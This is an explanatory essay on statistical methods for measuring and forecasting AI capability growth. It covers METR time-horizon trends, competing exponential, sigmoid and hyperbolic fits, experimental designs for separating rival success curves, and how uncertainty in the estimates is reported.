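Models in the same family share much of their training method but differ in compute. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family, the first principal component of benchmark scores rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with R² above 0.9. Scores within a family will therefore correlate strongly whether compute improves one ability or many separate ones.

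Comparisons between model families are more informative. If one ability determined all scores, families could differ in how much compute they need to reach a given level of ability, but at that level they would have the same expected score on every benchmark. On a plot of coding scores against general-knowledge scores, all families would therefore follow the same curve. A family trained mainly on code, such as StarCoder, might lie clearly off that curve. Explaining its scores would then require a second ability, even if the benchmark scales are nonlinear.

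### When equally accurate systems disagree

Two systems can have the same total score but answer individual questions differently. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared answers to 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 disciplines. Pairs of systems with comparable accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions. Among systems with accuracy above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%. These figures include questions to which both systems gave wrong but different answers.

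Such rates do not by themselves count against one general ability. Suppose two systems have the same ability and a 70% chance of success on every question. If their results are independent, exactly one will be right on 42% of the questions. If both instead have a 95% chance on half the questions and a 45% chance on the other half, that share falls to about 30%. Yang and Wang argue that the differences are not random noise because the systems answered with fixed prompts and settings. But a system can make the same mistake every time because of an accident of wording, and such mistakes may follow no pattern across questions.

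A repeatable pattern would be stronger evidence of more than one ability. If one of two equally accurate systems is better at chemistry and the other at law, and the same holds on new questions, one ability cannot explain their answers. Yang and Wang found signs of patterned errors in a different task, in which AI systems labeled news reports for a study of Russian state television. Labels from some systems reproduced the original finding that the reports tend to credit officials with good economic news, while labels from others suggested the opposite. Random errors would normally weaken such an effect rather than reverse it.

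## Comparing growth trends and checking them against later systems

A claim about the pace of AI progress needs a second model, a trend fitted to the horizons that the success curves give. With h for the 50% time horizon and d for the release date, METR's trend is a straight line in the logarithm:

ln h = a + g × d

The horizon then grows exponentially and doubles every ln 2 / g. Thousands of runs go into estimating the horizons, but the trend has few data points. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the new suite had results for only 11 record-setting systems.

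With so few points, the growth rate depends heavily on the analyst's starting date. METR gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the horizon grows by factors of 3.6, 6.9 and 17 a year. The growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite. It fell to 131 days on the new suite, which lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

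### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

The best-fitting curve also depends on how the analyst measures errors. Suppose two systems have horizons of 1 minute and 300 minutes. Curve A predicts 10 and 300 minutes, and curve B predicts 1 and 240. Curve A has the smaller error in minutes (9 against 60), but curve B has the smaller error as a ratio (a factor of 1.25 against 10).

| | Curve A | Curve B |
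|---|---|---|
| Total squared error in minutes | 81 | 3,600 |
| Total squared error in natural logarithms | 5.3 | 0.05 |

A fits far better if errors are measured in minutes, because the longest horizon dominates the total error, but B fits far better if they are measured in logarithms, because a tenfold miss then counts the same at any length. Logarithms suit METR's horizons better, since the uncertainty in each horizon is roughly proportional to its size, often a factor of two in each direction.

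After METR measured GPT-5, a forum post claimed that a hyperbola, A/(T − d)^q, fitted the horizons better than an exponential. Such a hyperbola becomes infinite at date T. In *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential*, the pseudonymous gjm found that the post had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. The post then compared squared errors in the horizons, which were 0.21 for the hyperbola with q = 2 and 1.29 for the exponential. When gjm fitted the exponential to the horizons as well, its error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. A hyperbola fitted to the logarithms did much worse, with a total error of 6.9. The post's writer accepted the correction.

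Two more of gjm's fits give reason not to rely on the exponential either. A double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows, looked almost the same as the exponential and had a very similar error. A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, had a lower error, though it also had more parameters. The double exponential predicts much faster growth than the exponential, and the sigmoid predicts much slower growth.

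### Four trajectories for the same results

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) combined the two models into a single item response model. In this model, a task's latent difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, with some scatter, and the systems' latent abilities follow a curve in release date. If ability rises linearly with release date, the horizon grows exponentially. Moss compared this linear trend with a quadratic, a power law that can speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve with a ceiling on ability.

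Moss scored each curve by estimating how well it predicts observations left out one at a time. The total log scores differed by at most about 6, which Moss reads as a tie. The gap is uncertain because each total adds up many noisy terms and results on related tasks are not independent. If a gap of 6 were certain, it would favour the better curve by about 400 to 1. The forecasts differ much more, as the average dates for crossing two 50% horizons show (95% intervals in brackets).

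| Curve in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

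An analyst who fitted only the straight line would put the 125-year horizon no earlier than June 2031, a year and a half after the quadratic's average date. Each row's interval is also too narrow, as Moss points out, because the model treats the human times as exactly known. Moss's 80% horizons, which are much shorter than METR's, make all the dates later but don't bring the curves closer together.

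The near-tie is not very surprising, because when one observation is left out, the fit still includes the same system's other results, which show roughly how able the system is. The growth curve therefore adds little to the prediction, and the score hardly tests it. Leaving out whole systems, preferably the latest ones, would test the curve better.

A METR researcher replied under the post that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted the curves to the old and new data combined, and the scores moved closer together, to within about 3 points. The early systems also produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fitted well. Older results can narrow down the shape only if one curve describes the whole period. If the pace changed around 2024, the early systems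 provide little evidence about how growth curves now.

Moss also found that the fitted power law accelerates, and concluded that under this model the data do not support slower-than-exponential growth. But the saturating curve, which eventually slows down, fits about as well. A power law must either speed up throughout or slow down throughout, so it cannot represent growth that speeds up and then levels off. The finding therefore holds for power laws but does not rule out a plateau.

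#### A singularity date that came from the prior

Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior, so the estimate came mostly from the prior rather than the data.

The hyperbola A/(T − d)^q shows how this can happen. At Moss's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months, the horizon grows by a factor of 48 in two years. A hyperbola that becomes infinite five years after the end of that period matches the exponential at the period's first and last points if q is 11.5, and is never more than 15% below it in between. If q is 21, a hyperbola that becomes infinite ten years after the end of the period passes through the same two points and stays within 8% of the exponential. The horizons are uncertain by a factor of about two, so they can't distinguish these curves. An analyst who fixes q in advance gets a definite date for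 when the hyperbola becomes infinite, but the choice of q determines that date.

### A sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 record-setting systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

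h = γ / (1 + exp(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here γ is the ceiling. The horizon grows fastest, in minutes per month, at the inflection, when it is half the ceiling. Ge and colleagues estimated from their fit that the inflection fell on 6 June 2025, before the last systems in their data were released.

They added a second model to explain why growth might look exponential before it stops. In this model, the horizon is the product of a base capability and a boost from reasoning, meaning training that teaches a system to work through a problem before it answers. If each part follows its own sigmoid, the second can keep overall growth going after the first has levelled off. Their fit put the inflection for base capability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. But every system in their data from OpenAI's o3 onwards reasons, so these later results measure only the product, and how it divides between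 the two parts depends on the assumed sigmoid shapes.

Ge and colleagues compared five fits by their mean squared error in minutes. The second column shows what each fit was designed to optimise.

| Curve | Fitted to minimise or maximise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Squared error in minutes | 27 |
| Product model with sigmoids | Likelihood of the task results | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in log minutes | 340 |
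| Product model with splines | Likelihood of the task results | 512 |
| Product model with exponentials | Likelihood of the task results | 2,875 |

Only the single sigmoid was fitted to minimise the error in the last column. By a rough calculation from METR's published horizons, an exponential fitted in the same way has a mean squared error of about 75. Most of the gap between 340 and 27 therefore comes from scoring the exponential on an error it was not fitted to minimise. The sigmoid still fits better than the refitted exponential, but it has an extra parameter, and when error is measured in minutes, the comparison depends mainly on the last few systems.

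Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair because the loss functions differ, note that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it, and describe continued exponential growth as plausible. They say their aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. The later conference version has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, though they still say in the abstract that they are not making a rigorous forecast.

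### What later systems ruled out

The sigmoid predicts that no horizon will exceed its ceiling, which METR's later measurements can contradict. Ge and colleagues do not state the ceiling, but it is twice the curve's value at the inflection. METR's horizons on either side of the inflection date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4. The curve's value at the inflection is therefore a little over 100 minutes, and the ceiling is about 3.5 hours.

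Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last system in the fit, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had already passed the fitted ceiling. METR estimated 289 minutes for it on the same suite. The interval for that estimate started at 110 minutes, so this result alone could not refute the ceiling, but it removes most of the evidence for one. If an analyst adds Claude Opus 4.5 and repeats the fit in minutes, a sigmoid with a ten-hour ceiling and an exponential with no ceiling have nearly the same squared error. The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different ceilings. METR gives this sensitivity as a reason for not fitting sigmoids.

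Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, with a horizon of about 12 hours on the new suite. That suite gives somewhat longer horizons, but raising the ceiling by 55%, as much as GPT-5's horizon increased, would bring it only to about 5.4 hours. The result is fairly robust to METR's choices of method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because the system had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Capping all human times at eight hours typically lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%. When changes were combined, the lowest estimate was a little over five hours, using only private tasks and correcting for noise in the human times. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

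These results make a ceiling of 3.5 hours untenable. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* draws the same conclusion from a plot of the fitted sigmoid against the next AI system. The results do not refute the product model, because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, and they do not determine the growth rate. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, six months of growth would give 6.8 hours at a doubling time of 196 days, 9.4 hours at 131 days and 14.8 hours at 89 days. With an error of a factor of two in either direction, 12 hours is compatible with all three.

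Later systems have also contradicted a forecast of faster growth. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, included a curve that grew faster than an exponential. *tdko's Shortform* reports that this curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while METR measured 25 minutes for GPT-5 that August. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached only about 70 minutes with METR's standard fit. These results rule out that curve, but a faster-than-exponential curve that starts lower or bends later could still fit.

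### A ceiling ten times higher

Ge and colleagues' sigmoid was easy to test because it put the latest system in their data at about 80% of the ceiling. At that point, a sigmoid has about one-fifth the value of the exponential it initially followed. With a higher ceiling, the gap at the latest system would be much smaller.

The sigmoid equals E / (1 + E/K), where E is that exponential and K is the ceiling. Suppose the horizon is now 12 hours, the ceiling is 120 hours, and the exponential doubles every four months.

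| Time | Exponential | Sigmoid | Exponential divided by sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months ago | 6.7 hours | 6.3 hours | 1.06 |
| Now | 13.3 hours | 12 hours | 1.11 |
| In four months | 26.7 hours | 21.8 hours | 1.22 |
| In 13 months | 133 hours | 63 hours | 2.1 |
| In two years | 853 hours | 105 hours | 8.1 |

The sigmoid is now 10% below the exponential. Its current doubling time is 4.4 months, compared with 4 for the exponential, and Moss's interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months includes both. The gap will reach a factor of 2.1 when the exponential has risen another tenfold, which takes about 13 months. Even then, the gap will be about as large as the error in a single horizon, so an analyst would probably need several systems to detect it.

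METR's suite could not distinguish the sigmoid from the exponential, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable and both curves in the example pass that limit within four months. Systems on either curve would be recorded as "at least 16 hours", and so would a system whose progress had stopped at 20 hours. The 2026 measurements therefore exclude low ceilings but are compatible with any ceiling well above the suite's range.

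### A break in the trend or a steady acceleration

Growth may also have changed pace once instead of following one smooth curve. Epoch AI had reported that its capability index rose faster from April 2024. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, found a similar break in METR's data. The post estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold since. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computation.

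Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on METR's horizons, the capability index and two other measures. One was a single straight line, another was a line with one break allowed, and a third used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning systems. The other five, including a quadratic and a hyperbola, accelerated smoothly. Epoch fitted all eight by least squares and used the logarithm of METR's horizons, so the comparison avoids the mismatch in Ge and colleagues' table.

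Epoch's test was also closer to a real forecast than Moss's. Epoch fitted each curve to the systems released up to a certain date, measured the errors over the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. On METR's horizons, the capability index and a mathematics index, the pair of separate lines did best overall. Reasoning systems had a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. On a fourth measure, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line did best.

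This is good evidence of an acceleration in programming and mathematics, but much weaker evidence about its shape. On each of the first three measures, several of the smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, and Epoch concludes that it cannot give a precise growth rate. The cause is also uncertain, because developers began to use more computation per answer, more reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning within the same few months, so their effects can't be separated by timing. Some of the acceleration in METR's data could even come from the estimated human times, since METR warns in its note on limitations that a systematic error in these estimates for the longest tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

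Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether a trend is modelled with a break or a smooth acceleration. Suppose the doubling time has fallen from seven months to four. Under a single-break model, it stays at four months and the horizon never becomes infinite. But if each doubling took 92% as long as the one before, the same fall would have taken about seven doublings, or three years. If that pattern continues, the remaining doublings take 4 + 3.68 + 3.39 + … = 4/(1 − 0.92) = 50 months, so the horizon would become infinite in just over four years.

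The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will automate coding and research, has a parameter in its timelines model for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before. METR's note says there is little data on this parameter, although changing it can move the forecast arrival of the first system able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

Some forecasters instead infer faster-than-exponential growth from a theoretical argument. A system that succeeded at least 80% of the time on every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite 80% horizon, whereas exponential growth would keep the horizon finite at every date. The argument depends on whether such a system is possible. If there is always some minimum chance of an unrecoverable error per hour of work, success falls below 80% on long enough tasks, and the horizon stays finite however capable the system becomes.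 METR's results cannot settle this question because they include no tasks long enough to test it.

### How the prior sets the forecast

When several curves fit equally well, an analyst's forecast depends on how plausible each curve seemed beforehand. Suppose two analysts accept Moss's scores as a tie and consider only the straight line and the quadratic. One gives the straight line a 90% probability and the other gives it 10%. Averaging Moss's dates with those weights puts the 125-year horizon in about April 2032 for the first analyst and March 2030 for the second. More draws from either model would not narrow this gap. If a third analyst gives the saturating curve a 20% probability, there is no average date, because the horizon may never reach 125 years.

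An analyst can also put a prior on how long a trend will last, without choosing a curve. Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's Law as a default when we don't understand the process, which means expecting a trend to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, AI progress had continued for seven years, and the post gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within another two.

That figure depends on the formula and on when the trend is taken to have started. The formula assumes that a trend that has lasted s years will continue for at least x more with probability s/(s + x), so the chance that a seven-year trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or about 22%. Under this formula, the median remaining time is seven years and the average is infinite. If the average should be seven years, as the post's wording suggests, then keeping the same family of distributions requires squaring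 s/(s + x), which raises the chance of an end within two years to 40%. If the trend is instead the faster growth since 2024, it was only about two years old, and the original formula gives a 50% chance that it ends within the next two.

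## Choosing new data that separate the rivals

When rival models fit the existing results equally well, an analyst can look for new data that would separate them. The analyst plots what each surviving model predicts for every condition that evaluators could test, and finds where the predictions differ most relative to the sampling error. The analyst then estimates the cost of collecting data there and simulates the planned study under each model. Before the study starts, the analyst writes down which results would count against which model, because it is easy to adjust a model's curve to fit the results afterwards.

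The logistic and Weibull curves that agree at both of METR's reported horizons make a good test case. Both have a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 11.9 minutes.

### Where the curves differ enough

According to *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022), an early rule by Hunter and Reiner was to fit both models to the existing data and run the next experiment where their predictions differ most. For more than two models, Schwaab (2006) sums the squared differences over all pairs. In 1967 Box and Hill also accounted for the variance of the predictions, because a large difference is less useful where the predictions are uncertain.

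The random variation in the results matters too. Let p be the success rate under the curve being tested and q the rate under its rival. Suppose the analyst wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting the tested curve if it is true, and an 80% chance of rejecting it if the rival is true. With one independent run per task, the number of tasks needed is about

n = [(1.645 × √(p(1−p)) + 0.842 × √(q(1−q))) / (p − q)]²

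The table applies this to a test of the logistic curve against the Weibull. The last column gives the time people would need to do every task once.

| Human time | Success, logistic | Success, Weibull | Tasks needed | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 seconds | 99.0% | 98.4% | 2,000 | 9 |
| 30 minutes | 64.4% | 65.3% | 19,000 | 9,500 |
| 4 hours | 23.4% | 16.1% | 190 | 760 |
| 8 hours | 14.4% | 5.1% | 67 | 540 |
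| 13 hours | 10.0% | 1.5% | 50 | 650 |
| 24 hours | 6.2% | 0.2% | 51 | 1,200 |

The gap between the curves is widest for tasks of about eight hours, but fewer results are needed to separate the curves with 13-hour tasks because success rates near zero vary less by chance. Half-hour tasks help measure the 50% horizon but are nearly useless for telling these curves apart.

Hamilton (2026) estimated that separating the curves at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. The post gives the same failure rate for both curves, presumably by mistake, but the estimate is about right. Where the logistic curve in the table predicts 0.01% failures, the Weibull predicts 0.037%, and telling them apart would take about 14,500 tasks. A person would have to finish each task in less than a tenth of a second, so nobody could build such tasks for this AI system.

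### What the data would cost

In another study, METR assumed that skilled human work costs $150 an hour, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, having a person do each task once would cost about $80,000 for the 67 eight-hour tasks and $97,500 for the 50 13-hour tasks. Evaluators also have to build the tasks, and if building one takes more than about seven hours regardless of the task's length, the set of 13-hour tasks is cheaper overall.

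The actual cost would probably be higher. METR counts only successful attempts when it times a task, and people succeed only about a fifth of the time on 12-hour tasks. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, timing 50 such tasks could cost nearly half a million dollars.

Timing people on the 17-second tasks takes only nine hours, but somebody has to build 2,000 different tasks with almost no mistakes. If 0.6% of them were impossible, a system that followed the logistic curve would fail about 1.6% of the time, which is the rate the Weibull curve predicts.

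### Letting the rival curve adjust

These sample sizes assume that the analyst knows both curves exactly. But the analyst will refit the curves to the new results, and refitting may bring the wrong curve closer to them. Atkinson and Fedorov's T-optimality criterion, published in 1975, allows for this. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) explains that the analyst fixes one model, refits the other to it as closely as possible, and chooses the conditions that leave the largest gap. Atkinson notes that, for linear models, this design maximises the power of the test between them. A later version measures the gap by the expected difference in log-likelihood, which suits success-or-failure data.

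Refitting a Weibull curve by changing its shape from 0.7 to 0.47, while keeping its 50% horizon at one hour, also gives 10% success at 13 hours. This shortens its 80% horizon from 11.9 minutes to 5.3, so the analyst needs good data on short tasks to exclude it. Since each curve has two adjustable parameters, a useful design needs at least three task lengths.

If the logistic curve is true and the analyst has no earlier results, ruling out the best-fitting Weibull curve with the same error rates would take about 500 tasks, by a large-sample approximation. These would be split into roughly 260 tasks of one minute, 160 of one hour and 90 of 13 hours. Replacing the one-minute tasks with 12-minute ones would raise the total to about 1,300, because a Weibull curve can match the logistic more closely over a narrower range of task lengths. METR's 228 tasks are spread over many lengths, so it is unsurprising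 that Hamilton found the two curves nearly tied.

The best design also depends on parameter values that the analyst has to guess. One solution is to choose each new condition in light of the results so far. In *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung used such a method to compare power, exponential and hyperbolic forgetting curves.

Intuition is a poor substitute for these calculations. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* describes a 2018 study in which experts in economics and behavioural science chose settings for an economic game to separate rival models. Their design was more expensive and less informative than one chosen by computer.

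### Stating the verdict in advance

Suppose earlier results have pinned down both curves well enough that the only doubt is which one is right about 13-hour tasks, and an evaluator runs 50 independent tasks of that length once each. The logistic curve predicts an average of five successes, and the Weibull predicts 0.8. The analyst could decide beforehand to count zero or one success against the logistic and three or more against the Weibull, and to treat two as inconclusive. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each result under each curve.

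| | 0 or 1 success | 2 successes | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic is true | 3% | 8% | 89% |
| Weibull is true | 82% | 14% | 4% |

This rule tests each curve in turn, so a result can count against either one. Giles (2016) describes how Chambers and Cox did the same in 1967 for the logistic and the probit, a very similar S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution. Their tests needed fairly large samples to have much power.

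The analyst should also simulate how the study could go wrong. If the Weibull is true but the tasks that evaluators believe take 13 hours really take 8, the chance of three or more successes, and so of wrongly rejecting the Weibull, rises from 4% to 47%. If the logistic is true but the 50 tasks consist of ten families of five near-copies that always succeed or fail together, the chance of no successes, and so of wrongly rejecting the logistic, rises to 35%.

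*Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* treats such simulation as critical, because if the analyst cannot recover the right model from simulated data, the real experiment will probably be uninformative too. It also notes that good designs often use conditions where one model makes an extreme prediction, as the Weibull does at 13 hours.

### Why repeated runs and sibling tasks add less

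The design effect measures how much information an evaluator loses by repeating tasks instead of trying new ones:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

m is the number of runs per task, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would estimate the average success rate equally well.

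GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon. If it succeeded half the time on each of those, and the rest were split equally between tasks it always passed and tasks it always failed, ρ is about 0.67. With eight runs per task, the design effect is then 5.7, so 400 runs on 50 tasks give about as much information as 71 independent runs. Even unlimited runs on the same 50 tasks would give no more than 75 independent runs would.

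Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured ρ for AI systems on two benchmarks. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. They ran GPT-5 64 times on each of the 53 easiest GAIA questions, where ρ was 0.77. These 3,392 runs are worth about 68 independent ones. Yet the first standard error formula that they recommend treats all runs as independent, which here would make the error about seven times too small. (This matters only for conclusions about other questions like these. For the average on those 53 questions alone, the extra runs help a great deal.)

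Their later formula does separate the two sources of variance, and it shows that using more tasks helps. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. The five-to-one ratio implies a ρ of 0.83, higher than any they measured on GAIA or FRAMES, but the standard error is still 65% lower when ρ is 0.5.

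Runs can also differ more than tasks do. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of AI systems that hold spoken conversations, ρ for task completion was 0.27 to 0.31. At ρ = 0.3, eight runs give as much information as 2.6 independent ones, compared with 1.4 at ρ = 0.67.

The same formula applies to tasks from the same family, with m as the number of tasks per family. If 50 tasks come from ten families of five and results within a family correlate at 0.4, the design effect is 2.6, so the 50 tasks provide about as much information as 19 unrelated ones. Adding families would help more than enlarging the existing ones.

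### Tasks, runs, timings or logs

An evaluator who already has a large pool of tasks should usually try more of them before repeating any. If tasks are expensive to build and runs are cheap, some repetition makes sense. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per task is about

m = √((cost of a task / cost of a run) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

Suppose a 13-hour task costs $2,000 to build and time, a run costs $20, and ρ is 0.67. The formula gives seven runs per task, close to METR's usual eight. Compared with single runs on slightly more tasks, this reduces the variance by about a quarter. If ρ is 0.3, the best number of runs is 15. But The Decoder reports that METR allowed up to $10,000 per run in its study of agents trying to speed up language model training, and at that price one run per task would be best. Repeated runs can still be worth paying for when the question is about hazards within a task,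 because single runs can't show whether runs agree.

New long tasks have already helped. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 narrowed when METR increased its number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But the 95% interval for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 still ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

Money is better spent on more human timings when an error in the times could be mistaken for the difference between the models. METR estimated the times for 26 of its 31 longest tasks rather than measuring them, and the simulation above shows how badly a wrong time can distort a test's result. If each of those 26 tasks took eight hours and every attempt succeeded, timing them all once would take 208 hours and cost about $31,000. METR has already paid to build these tasks, so timing them may improve the evidence more cheaply than adding new ones.

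Step-level logs are useful when the models make different predictions about what happens during a run. Suppose a system succeeds on a three-hour task a quarter of the time. If the hazard were constant, 49% of the failures would happen in the first hour. If it fell in proportion to 1/(h + t), where t is the time since the run began and h is one hour, 67% would. About 50 failed runs of that task would separate the two models with the same error rates as before. The failures must come from the same task, because pooling tasks with different constant hazards can also produce many early failures.

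Logs are easy to keep, but someone has to decide where each run went wrong. An agent may make a fatal mistake long before its effects show, and two readers may disagree about which step it was. Logs also leave some questions about causes open, and changing the length or format of the task may be more informative for those.

### When no affordable data will decide

As AI systems improve, the tasks needed to separate the curves become longer and more expensive. For a system with a 12-hour horizon, the curves in the table predict 10% and 1.5% success at 156 hours, or about four working weeks. Paying people $150 an hour to complete 50 such tasks once each would cost about $1.2 million, excluding the cost of building the tasks and of failed attempts. None of the 228 tasks in METR's suite is nearly that long.

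The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues have since added may not help, because Newsroom America describes the human completion times for these tasks as estimates. In one of the new open-ended tasks, AI systems had to design evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. A low success rate on such tasks could reflect the need for judgment as much as the length of the work, so it would be a poor test of either curve.

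An evaluator could instead use an older AI system with a horizon of about an hour. If METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more were independent and all took about 13 hours, the logistic curve would predict three successes and the Weibull curve 0.5. An evaluator who rejected the logistic if the system had no successes would do so about 62% of the time if the Weibull were true and about 4% of the time if the logistic were true. This test needs no new tasks, but similarities between tasks in the same family would weaken it, and a curve that describes an older system may not describe newer ones.

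More data of the same kind will not settle some disputes. If two models are observationally equivalent, their predictions never differ, so no sample size n can separate them. If they differ only at failure rates of 0.01%, there may not be enough possible tasks to detect the difference. If the analyst lets the conversion from human time to difficulty take any shape, as Nguyen and Fithian do, running one system on more 13-hour tasks cannot separate the logistic from the Weibull. The evaluator would have to run systems of different ability on the same tasks instead.

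## Reporting the uncertainty that remains

Sometimes the data that would distinguish two models don't exist or cost too much to collect, and the analyst has to publish an estimate anyway, usually with a 95% confidence interval. The interval describes how the estimate would vary across other random samples of tasks and runs analyzed in the same way. The analyst computes it as if the curve, the scoring rule and the recorded human times were correct, so it leaves out any error in them.

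### What METR resamples

METR calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. According to its March 2026 note, the code redraws the task families at random with replacement, then the tasks within each family, then the runs of each task. With 79 families, a redraw omits any given family about 37% of the time and includes some others more than once. The code then recalculates the family weights, refits the success curve and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval.

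The code redraws families first because tasks in one family are often near-copies. A bootstrap that redrew only the runs would keep the same tasks every time, so it would measure only how much an AI system's behaviour varies between runs.

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from roughly 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because the system solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few results to show where it starts to fail. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

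METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems. It reports that the new values generally fell within the old intervals. This suggests that the intervals account reasonably well for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks, although the test is weak because the two suites share many tasks.

METR runs the bootstrap separately for each AI system, although all the systems attempt largely the same tasks. A redraw that includes many hard tasks would lower every system's horizon, so overlapping intervals don't show that two systems are indistinguishable. To compare two systems, an analyst should redraw the same families for both and calculate an interval for the ratio of their horizons.

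### Errors that every resample repeats

A mistake in the fitting code doesn't widen a bootstrap interval, because every refit repeats it. The penalty on slopes that METR corrected in March 2026 was such a mistake. Instead of the weighted log-likelihood L, the code had maximised

10 × L − b²

where b is the slope of the success curve. METR made the second term negligible by replacing the 10 with 100,000. Besides lengthening the 50% horizons of strong systems, the penalty had made 80% horizons too short for systems in general, and 50% horizons too short for weak ones.

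The effects differ because a flatter curve still has to match the system's overall success rate. Suppose a strong system succeeds on 70% of three-hour tasks, and its curve tilts around that point. Lowering the slope from 0.60 to 0.54 lengthens the 50% horizon from 12.3 to 14.4 hours but shortens the 80% horizon from 73 to 66 minutes. A weak system's curve tilts around a point where it succeeds less than half the time, so a lower slope shortens both its 50% and 80% horizons.

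Errors in the human times also stay the same in every resample. METR estimates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be too long than too short, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest systems.

Barry corrected for this with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". The analyst adds extra noise to the human times, measures how much the horizon changes, and extends the trend backwards to a noise level of zero. Barry created 200 noisier data sets at each level and fitted the formula

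new horizon / original horizon = exp(kλ)

Here λ is the variance of the added noise relative to the noise already present, and k is the fitted constant. Setting λ to −1 gives the corrected estimate. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction reduced the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, which implies that doubling the noise variance would lengthen the horizon by about 57%. But in the simulations with roughly that much added noise, the horizon lengthened by anywhere from 0% to 150%. Barry could not rule out any true correction from 0% to 60%.

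### Sixteen estimates for one system

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the noise. Leaving out the 34 public tasks cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes but changed most other systems' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%. Four machine-learning tasks were mainly responsible for the drop. Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0 to 50% of its runs on these tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry suspects that the result simply shows how much a few tasks can move a horizon.

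Barry also applied the noise correction to four success curves, with and without the public tasks. Together with the uncorrected values, calculated as before from Barry's percentage changes, this gives sixteen estimates of the same horizon, in hours:

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise-corrected | Private tasks | Private tasks, noise-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic with its own slope | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
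| Logistic times 0.995 | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
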